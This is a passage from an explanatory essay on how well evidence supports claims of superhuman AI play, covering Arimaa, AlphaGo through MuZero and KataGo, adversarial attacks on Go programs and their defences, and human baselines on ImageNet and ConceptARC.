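Sharp's rating is better evidence that the result was more than luck. At two minutes a move, its rating on the Arimaa website rose 315 points, from 2172 in 2014 to 2487 in 2015. Wu measured a gain of about 400 points in test games against the previous version, but he acknowledges that testing a program against itself can be biased, so 315 is probably the safer figure.

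Either gain is close to the improvement needed to explain the change in the Challenge score. In 2014, Sharp was about level with its closest computer rivals, and one of them, Ziltoid, lost the Challenge 7–2. That score implies a deficit of 218 Elo points, so going from 2–7 to 7–2 takes an improvement of about 435 points. Both estimates are rough, and the defenders were different in the two years. Sharp also won all 18 of its games in the 2015 computer championship and a preliminary tournament at faster speeds.

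Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck to win. He judged that it was at least close to the top players but had "a small way to go" before it would clearly dominate them. He still concluded that Arimaa had joined the games in which computers are the strongest players. The evidence fits his caution better than this conclusion. Sharp clearly played at a high human level in 2015, and it was more likely than not slightly better than the best person at normal playing speeds, but nine games were too few to establish that.

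People might have won with more time. In July 2015, Sharp, with some human assistance, began a correspondence game against a team that included many top players, with a week for each move. Wu expected the team to be the favourite. A week gives people time to check one another's ideas for tactical mistakes that a program would exploit in an ordinary game.

### After the Challenge

A longer match could have settled the question, but the Challenge closed as soon as Sharp won it, and the annual computer championship ended the same year. Lewis (2015), in *Game Over, Arimaa?*, asked whether the game still had any reason to exist, and reported Syed's announcement in May that he would step down as leader of the Arimaa community. In a profile by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, Wu predicted that people would keep playing. People do still play, and Brown won the human world championship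 again in 2026.

Syed (2015) accepted that Sharp had won the Challenge, but he had originally hoped for more. The Arimaa site had called for "new and radically different ways" of reproducing human strategic ability, because such methods were expected to be useful far beyond games. Sharp won with a carefully improved version of the search that chess programs already used. Syed had ruled out special hardware, but he could not stop a skilled programmer from adapting old methods to the new game.

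After DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, Syed offered another prize, $10,000 for an Arimaa program that learned in the same way and could beat Sharp in a ten-game match. Nobody has claimed the prize. That is weak evidence that Arimaa is hard for self-taught programs, since few people may have tried. Wu moved on to Go, where he built the self-taught program KataGo. Even a win might not show that the new program was stronger than Sharp, because a 6–4 score would presumably be enough, and a program equal to Sharp would do at least that well about 38% of the time.

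## Go and programs that teach themselves

Go has far fewer legal moves per turn than Arimaa, but chess-style search never produced a strong Go program, mainly because it was hard to write a good evaluation function. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it. The winner is the player whose stones occupy and surround more of the board at the end.

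### Why hand-written evaluation failed

A chess or Arimaa programmer can start by counting pieces, since the side with more is usually ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and counting them is a poor guide to who is winning. That depends on which groups of stones will survive and how much of the board they will control. Judging this can require looking many moves ahead, since a stone that looks useless now may decide a fight much later.

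Programmers tried to write down what experts know, such as common local patterns and ways to tell whether a group is safe. Their programs handled many specific situations well but judged the whole board badly. In 1994, Go Intellect won the computer world championship and then lost all three games against young human players, despite a head start of 15 stones. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the approach failed because Go was too subtle for anyone to find rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn the game for themselves.

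The first progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. A program using it plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end, where the rules decide the winner, and uses its share of wins to evaluate the position. It builds a search tree and plays more of these games from the branches that have done well. By 2013, a program of this type, Crazy Stone, could beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a head start of four stones, but it still could not beat professionals on equal terms.

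Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968, beginner level to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman level to 2017. Progress from beginner to superhuman level therefore took at least 30 years. The 1987 date is less certain than the 2017 date because early programs rarely played in human tournaments, so Grace had to rely on informed guesses about their strength.

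### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of weights that training adjusts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main ones. The policy network estimates which moves are worth considering, and the value network estimates who will win.

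The team first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it chose the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team then had a copy of the network play earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make the moves from games it won more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

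The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. The team solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each.

During a game, AlphaGo searched the moves that the policy network favoured. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. The combination won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two methods. The search worked better when the original human-imitating network suggested moves than when the stronger self-play copy did. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves,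 while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

### The matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, then played professionals on a full-sized board with no head start for either side. Professional ranks run from 1 to 9 dan. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Opponent | Date | AlphaGo's score | Conditions |
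|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion, 2 dan | October 2015 | 5–0 | Many machines with 176 GPUs |
| Lee Sedol, 9 dan, winner of 18 international titles | March 2016 | 4–1 | Two hours each, then three 60-second periods; 48 TPUs |
| Leading professionals, online | December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 | Nearly all fast games, with periods of 20 or 30 seconds |
| Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | May 2017 | 3–0 | Three-game match in Wuzhen, China; one machine with 4 TPUs |

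The matches against Lee and Ke were even shorter than Sharp's Arimaa Challenge. A program only as good as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, and one only as good as Ke would win all three games one time in eight. Luck cannot explain 60 straight wins, but those were fast games, which probably favour a program because people have little time to check their moves.

Grace concedes that three games against Ke did not prove AlphaGo better, but strengthens the case with a later match between programs. AlphaGo Zero, a newer version, beat AlphaGo Master, the version that had played Ke, 89–11. If Master would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke, Zero should win more than half. Master's chance of winning each game against Ke was almost certainly above 11%, because a player with that chance would win three in a row only about once in 750 attempts. Like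 the Elo formula, this argument assumes that an advantage over another program carries over to people. Even if only part of it carried over, the case for superhuman play in 2017 would be strong.

AlphaGo lost only one of its 74 official games, the fourth game against Lee. It was ahead until Lee's 78th move, which its networks had not ranked as his most likely choice. It then failed to find the right continuation. Aja Huang of DeepMind said a few months later that the team had fixed the weakness.

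### The self-play algorithm

AlphaGo had started from human games. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games at all. It has a single network in place of the separate policy and value networks, and its search no longer plays quick games to the end. Training repeats a loop:

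1. The network takes in the current position and the recent moves. It outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) for the player to move.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by p and v.
3. For every position in the game, the program stores how often the search tried each move, written as a share π of all the tries, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
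4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The program then plays more games with the adjusted network.

The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network alone suggests. Training the network to predict the search's choices gives the next search better suggestions to start from, so it can find better moves again. The game results correct the network's value estimates, since the rules determine who won.

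### Choosing which move to search

Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not evaluated before. At every step it takes the move a with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The first term favours moves with a high average value. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

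Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 100 simulations, so that √N = 10. The numbers are invented:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 69 | 0.30 | 5 / 70 = 0.071 | 0.371 |
| B | 0.4 | 24 | 0.22 | 4 / 25 = 0.160 | **0.380** |
| C | 0.1 | 7 | 0.24 | 1 / 8 = 0.125 | 0.365 |

The next simulation tries B, although B has the lowest average value, because the network gave it a high probability and the search has tried it much less often than A. Suppose the simulation reaches a new position that the network values at −0.03 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's average drops to (24 × 0.22 − 0.03) / 25 = 0.21 and its score to about 0.365. A now has the highest score, about 0.372, so the following simulation tries A.

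When the search ends in competitive play, the program takes the most visited move, which here is A. During training, it picks each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, in proportion to visits, so that the games differ. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position so that the search can try moves the network underrates.

### The training loss

If the search had stopped after those first 100 simulations, the shares π for A, B and C would have been 69%, 24% and 7%. The network had given them 50%, 40% and 10%. Training measures such gaps with a loss, a number that it tries to make as small as possible:

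loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. With natural logarithms, it is 0.86 in the example and would fall to 0.78 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term penalises large weights, which helps to stop the network from memorising its training games. In this term, θ stands for all the network's weights and λ is a small constant.

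Training lowered the average loss over batches of 2,048 positions drawn from the most recent 500,000 games. As a safeguard, Silver and colleagues had each candidate network play 400 games against the best network so far. They used the candidate to generate new games only if it won more than 55% of those 400.

### What changed without human games

DeepMind's first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the time limits of the Lee match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, using 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games, and produced the version that beat Master 89–11.

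The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of removing human games, because the program also had a better network. When the team trained different designs on the same data, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

The team also trained the new network design to imitate human moves. That version predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for the self-taught version, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The two shared a network design, but the imitator, unlike the original AlphaGo, had no chance to improve through self-play. Master did, and it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. It started from human games and still lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also relied on some hand-written features and quick simulated games played to the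 end, so human games were not the only difference. The experiments show that a program can become superhuman at Go without human examples, but not that human examples hold a program back.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences during training, then dropped some of them for variations that people had not known. Human beginners soon learn about the ladder, a chain of forced threats to capture that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training.

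The program learned without human games, but its programmers still built in some knowledge of Go. They supplied the rules, including the legal moves and the scoring, and designed the network for a square grid. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, which turns every training position into eight.

Even the finished network depended heavily on search. It had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves from its probabilities alone, compared with 5,185 for the full program. These numbers are not comparable with human ratings. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that games between related programs inflate the scale, so they included the Fan and Lee matches to tie it to human play, but those matches contain only ten games.

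### Chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that applies nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. It predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi games can be drawn. It does not use rotations or reflections of the board, because pawns move in only one direction. It also updates a single network continuously, without the 55% test.

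AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm, general network design and settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. The programmers also had to supply each game's rules and a way of representing its positions and moves. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong, though each trained player was as narrow as Sharp.

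DeepMind tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo, like Sharp, used alpha-beta search with hand-written evaluation functions. Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing and judging positions better. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Those times understate the computation involved, because 5,000 TPUs generated the games, and four hours on that many chips equals more than two years on one.

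AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in chess was smaller in a longer test. DeepMind published a fuller account in *Science* in 2018, and Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 57%, which implies a lead of about 52 Elo points. Its 64% score in the first match had implied a lead of about 100. Over 1,000 games, even the smaller lead is far too large to be explained by luck.

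AlphaZero's opponents in these matches were all programs. The claim that it is superhuman at chess depends on Stockfish already being much stronger than any person, which nobody seriously doubts. In Go, it played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days, so its 60–40 win does not show that it was stronger than the 40-day version.

### Learning the effects of moves

AlphaZero needs the rules during its search, to work out what position each imagined move would lead to. Its successor, MuZero, learns to predict what matters about those positions instead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected functions:

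- The **representation function** turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The **dynamics function** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The **prediction function** takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

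MuZero looks several moves ahead by applying the dynamics function repeatedly. The hidden state need not correspond to a board that a person could recognise, because the program is not trained to reconstruct the position. During training, the program runs the model through five steps of a real sequence of actions. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward that followed, the predicted value with the eventual result, and the predicted move probabilities with the choices of the search. The loss is the sum of these errors over the steps, plus the same kind of penalty on large weights.

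MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model still performed as well as AlphaZero's exact rules when searches ran for up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training.

MuZero does not need access to a game's rules while it considers future moves, but its training games still need software that applies those rules and reports who won. Planning without the rules is useful where nobody can write an exact simulator, although board games and video games already have one.

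Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari video games. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and its mean about 50 times, so a few games with very high scores must be raising the mean. These averages don't show that MuZero was superhuman in the strict sense at every game, partly because outscoring a tester is weaker evidence than beating a champion. Longer searches helped much less than in Go, with little gain beyond about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

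### Cutting the cost

AlphaZero's method needed more computing power than most researchers had. Facebook's reproduction of it for Go, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. David Wu, the developer of Sharp, later built KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and playing 4.2 million games against itself. One GPU would need about 1.4 years to do the same work, compared with 74 years for ELF's training. KataGo won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF.

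Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. AlphaZero's value prediction learns only from who won each game. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the result does not show where the mistake was. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which side will own each point of the board, so training can correct the part the network misjudged. In shorter runs without these extra predictions, the program needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

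Wu also varied the depth of the search. KataGo needed deep searches to learn which moves to play, but these slowed down the games, and it needed many finished games to learn to predict the winner. It therefore searched deeply on about a quarter of its turns and trained only on those, playing the others quickly to finish more games. With a fixed search depth, KataGo needed 1.37 times as much training.

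Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games, but Wu gave it some knowledge of Go. Its inputs mark, for example, which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, the tactic AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn. Without these inputs and two small Go-specific shortcuts, KataGo needed 1.55 times as much training. Multiplying the factors for all six improvements Wu tested gives about 9, much less than the overall 50-fold saving. Wu suspects that the short runs understated the improvements' value and that differences in software explain some of the remaining gap.

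A modest amount of human knowledge was still worth building into a program that played a single game. AlphaZero could do without it partly because DeepMind had the extra computing power this required.

### What the matches leave untested

The matches show that these programs win when both sides play ordinary, sensible Go, but show much less about how the programs play in strange positions. In self-play, both sides avoid moves that the current network rates as bad, so the training games contain few of the positions those moves would lead to. Random noise adds some variety but does not target the program's mistakes. A professional trying to win a match has little reason to search for them either, since an odd move that fails may lose the game.

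There is also no proof to fill the gap, as there was for the poker program Cepheus. Lee's fourth game showed that at least one version could make serious mistakes in a position it had reached through normal play.

Measuring how common such failures are takes many games against a fixed version of the program. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test it this way, but Wu had published KataGo's code and trained networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it.

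## Deliberate searches for weaknesses in superhuman programs

Matches mostly measure average-case performance, meaning how well a program does against the moves opponents usually make. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best able to exploit it. These can differ greatly. In a hypothetical example, a program loses every game in which a certain kind of position arises and wins 99.9% of the rest. If the position arises by chance in one game in a thousand, the program still wins 99.8% of its games, but an opponent who can force the position beats it every time.

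Bowling and colleagues calculated the worst case for their poker program, but nobody can do this for a Go program. If an opponent reliably beats a Go program, the program's worst case is at least that bad. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attack might succeed.

### Anti-computer tactics

By the 1990s, chess players were looking for weaknesses in chess programs. They built up advantages too slowly for a program's search to detect, and they avoided exchanging pieces because a simpler position has fewer legal moves, which lets the program search deeper. Short-term traps were useless because the search found them.

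Another tactic was to begin with unusual moves so the program could not use its stored openings. Kasparov tried this against Deep Blue in 1997, but it backfired, partly because the cautious style did not suit him. Arimaa players had more success by sacrificing pieces to start a rabbit attack, until Wu changed Sharp's evaluation function.

People found these tricks by playing against the programs and thinking about how they worked. For KataGo, researchers trained another program to search for weaknesses.

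### Training an attacker

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe the method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker, like KataGo, has a neural network and a tree search. It trains by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn. Its search predicts replies using KataGo's network instead of its own. The attack therefore requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do, but it does not require seeing the network's weights.

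A network with random weights would lose almost every game against a strong version of KataGo, so it would have difficulty learning how to win. The team therefore first trained the attacker against an early version from KataGo's public training history. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more before each move.

The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used. Human players would normally remove the attacker's stranded stones before scoring, so the wins depended partly on the scoring rules. When the team stopped KataGo from passing early, the first attacker lost all 1,000 games.

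Training a new attacker against the patched version took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker won by capturing stones.

### The ring of stones

The second attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

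Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A group's liberties are the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture it. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggested that it learned to count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group has branches but no loop. In a large ring, the totals can travel round, and the network can count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might then appear to have ten or fifteen, and so seem safe.

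Wu found that KataGo judged a position correctly again if he edited it to break the ring, even when the inner group was still surrounded. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training had done little to push the network towards a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right.

### Win rates and the human test

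Wang and colleagues tested the ring attack against KataGo while varying how long KataGo searched. A visit is one simulation in its tree search. The results below are for KataGo without the passing patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search clearly helps it, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last result is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 58% to 83%.

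Under the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% implies that the attacker is about 620 points stronger than KataGo. Yet Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the attacker convincingly. The formula fails here because it assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, while these results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Human games*, the team's record of Wang's game, notes that the test was imperfect because the attacker predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. But other novices also beat a copy that the team put on a public Go server.

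A person can also carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Under normal playing conditions, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account unconnected with the team. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

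Other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player who loses to novices should hardly ever win such games. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand. In separate work, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits.

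### Three attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

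In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. They wanted a program that would not make losing blunders that people avoid, that attackers would need a lot of computing power to learn to beat, and that could overcome any remaining weaknesses with extra search.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
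|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
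| Nine rounds against new attackers | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the move. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more. In February 2024, the developers added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training, but the May version still lost more than half its games to another form of the ring attack.

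For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but could still lose to new ones. A separately trained attacker needed less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. The defence did help, since this attacker won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker remained effective against much deeper searches. People find the successive ring attacks similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next.

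The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that the convolutional network caused the weakness. The team trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. It reached about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits, but an adapted ring attack still beat it in most games. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Wu could still be right about how KataGo miscounts, and the rarity of rings in self-play could explain why both types of network fail.

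All three defences made attacks harder, and blocking any one fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the experiments, thought that the gift attack and the separate attacker's version of the ring attack worked by delaying the collapse until it was too many moves ahead for the network to detect. If so, they resemble the slow attacks that people once used against chess programs.

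### The contest in 2025 and 2026

No later test of attacks on KataGo on this scale appears to have been published, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could beat the current version. In August 2026, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *Go Lives*, that the best-known attacks no longer work because KataGo has trained on them. He thinks there are many others that are harder for people to understand. His claim that the best-known attacks no longer work is plausible, but tests in 2023 also showed this before Wang's team gave the attacker more training.

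Research on other games suggests possible remedies. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained this way for a fighting game were generally harder to exploit than one trained with a single-player method. People still beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an attacker first. If it worked for Go, finding attacks to defend against could take fewer resources.

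In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He had studied the program for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Morse says Shin did not use the ring attack. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he played a sequence of more than 50 moves without error, settling a quarter of the board early. This simplified the game, which helps a player who starts ahead. It was an anti-computer tactic, but the opposite of the old chess advice to keep the position complicated.

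Morse estimates that another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who have the same head start. If Shin had a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. His preparation probably helped, but his unusual strength, the slower pace and KataGo's settings, which Morse says were not fully adjusted for handicap play, may have helped too. The match is not evidence that Shin could beat KataGo on equal terms, and he was not confident that he could consistently beat it even with two stones.

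### Whether such a program is superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. Pelrine's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Go programs are superhuman in this strict sense. He used only legal moves and exploited a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid. A computer found the method, but chess players also use computers to prepare for human opponents, and their wins still count.

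On the other side, a commenter on the same post imagined training an attacker on millions of queries to a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen. If somebody used what it found to beat the real Carlsen, the commenter thought it would be debatable who had really won. Morse argues that anyone who hunts for a human player's mistakes will find some. They are right that the comparison is uneven. Nobody can play thousands of training games against a person who never learns or gets tired, so nobody knows what such a search would find in a human player.

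However, people also have the advantage of learning during a match. A professional who lost a large ring of stones in one game would watch for the same attack in the next, while a program with fixed weights can keep losing in the same way until somebody retrains it. No professional is known to have a blind spot so large that they would lose even with a nine-stone head start.

Both sides' strongest points fit the narrower claim that strong Go programs are usually, but not always, superhuman. Gleave said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team had started saying "typically superhuman", and Wu called the programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. The 2022 version of KataGo was superhuman against players who did not know about the ring, but not against Pelrine, who did.

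Anyone who claims superhuman play should therefore report how much the opponents could prepare. Niemeijer's three weeks of preparation make his loss to the Stratego program Ataraxos more informative than a loss without preparation. But a program trained to find weaknesses can play far more games in that time than a person, and it might find one that he missed.

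## Fixed tests with human scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks don't change in response to the model, whereas Pelrine and Shin could study a Go program and change their play to suit it. Developers run a model through the tasks and compare its score with a human baseline, which is the score of a group of people along with details of who they were and the conditions they worked under. Developers can repeat the test with every new model but often measure the people only once, so a weak human score can affect claims about how models compare with people for years.

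### ImageNet and its two annotators

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the competition built on it, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if the official label was not among them.

Untrained people do badly at classifying ImageNet images, mostly because they do not know that some of the categories exist. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) therefore based its human scores on two annotators who had learned many of the categories. The first labelled 1,500 images with an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014. The second, who had practised less, labelled fewer images and had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images.

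The 5.1% became the standard human score. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and claimed to have surpassed human-level performance. However, a human error rate measured on 1,500 images has a standard error of

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points,

so a gap of 0.16 points was far too small to show that the program was better than even this one annotator. The winning program at the end of 2015 had an error rate of 3.57%, which is a much clearer lead.

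The result also depends on whether people may pool their answers. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images. If an error counts only when both were wrong, the human error rate is 2.4%, or five images, while GoogLeNet got ten wrong. Programs passed the second annotator in 2014 and the first in 2015. The pair's combined score is harder to beat, but it is based on very few images.

### Faulty labels

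Some answers are marked wrong on ImageNet because the labels are mistaken. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of the images, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. The official label can still be correct in these cases, since a photograph can show several objects and some categories overlap. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes how the images used to score programs were relabelled to allow several correct labels per image. It also traces how the old mistakes spread into other tests built from ImageNet.

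One of these is ImageNet-Hard, which collects images that programs tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of its images have a wrong label. One annotator checked the images that did not come from ImageNet itself, and correcting for that person's error rate raises the estimate to 44%.

Building a test from questions that programs fail makes such faults more common. Suppose 5% of a collection's labels are wrong, and a good program misses 10% of the correctly labelled images and 90% of the mislabelled ones. It then misses 9.5% of the collection (0.95 × 10%) because the images are hard and 4.5% (0.05 × 90%) because the labels are wrong. Nearly a third of the images in a "hard" test made from these misses would have wrong labels. A low score on such a test may result more from the wrong labels than from the program's mistakes.

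### ConceptARC and the number of attempts

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler set, now 480 puzzles, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside." It reported human accuracy of 91%.

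*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used unpublished data from the same study and found that people produced the correct grid only 73% of the time. It counted one attempt per puzzle, while the earlier score allowed up to three, which probably explains most of the difference.

They also gave three models from 2025 one attempt at each puzzle. The models received the grids either as images or as numbers that each stood for a colour. In some tests they could also write and run Python code. The people saw images and had no coding tool.

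| Solver | Grids as numbers | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73% | – |

All three models score below a human baseline of 91%, but o3 narrowly beats one of 73%. The 73% baseline is the fairer comparison because people had one attempt, as the models did. It supports only a narrow claim, though, because o3 scored far below people when it had to work from the same images.

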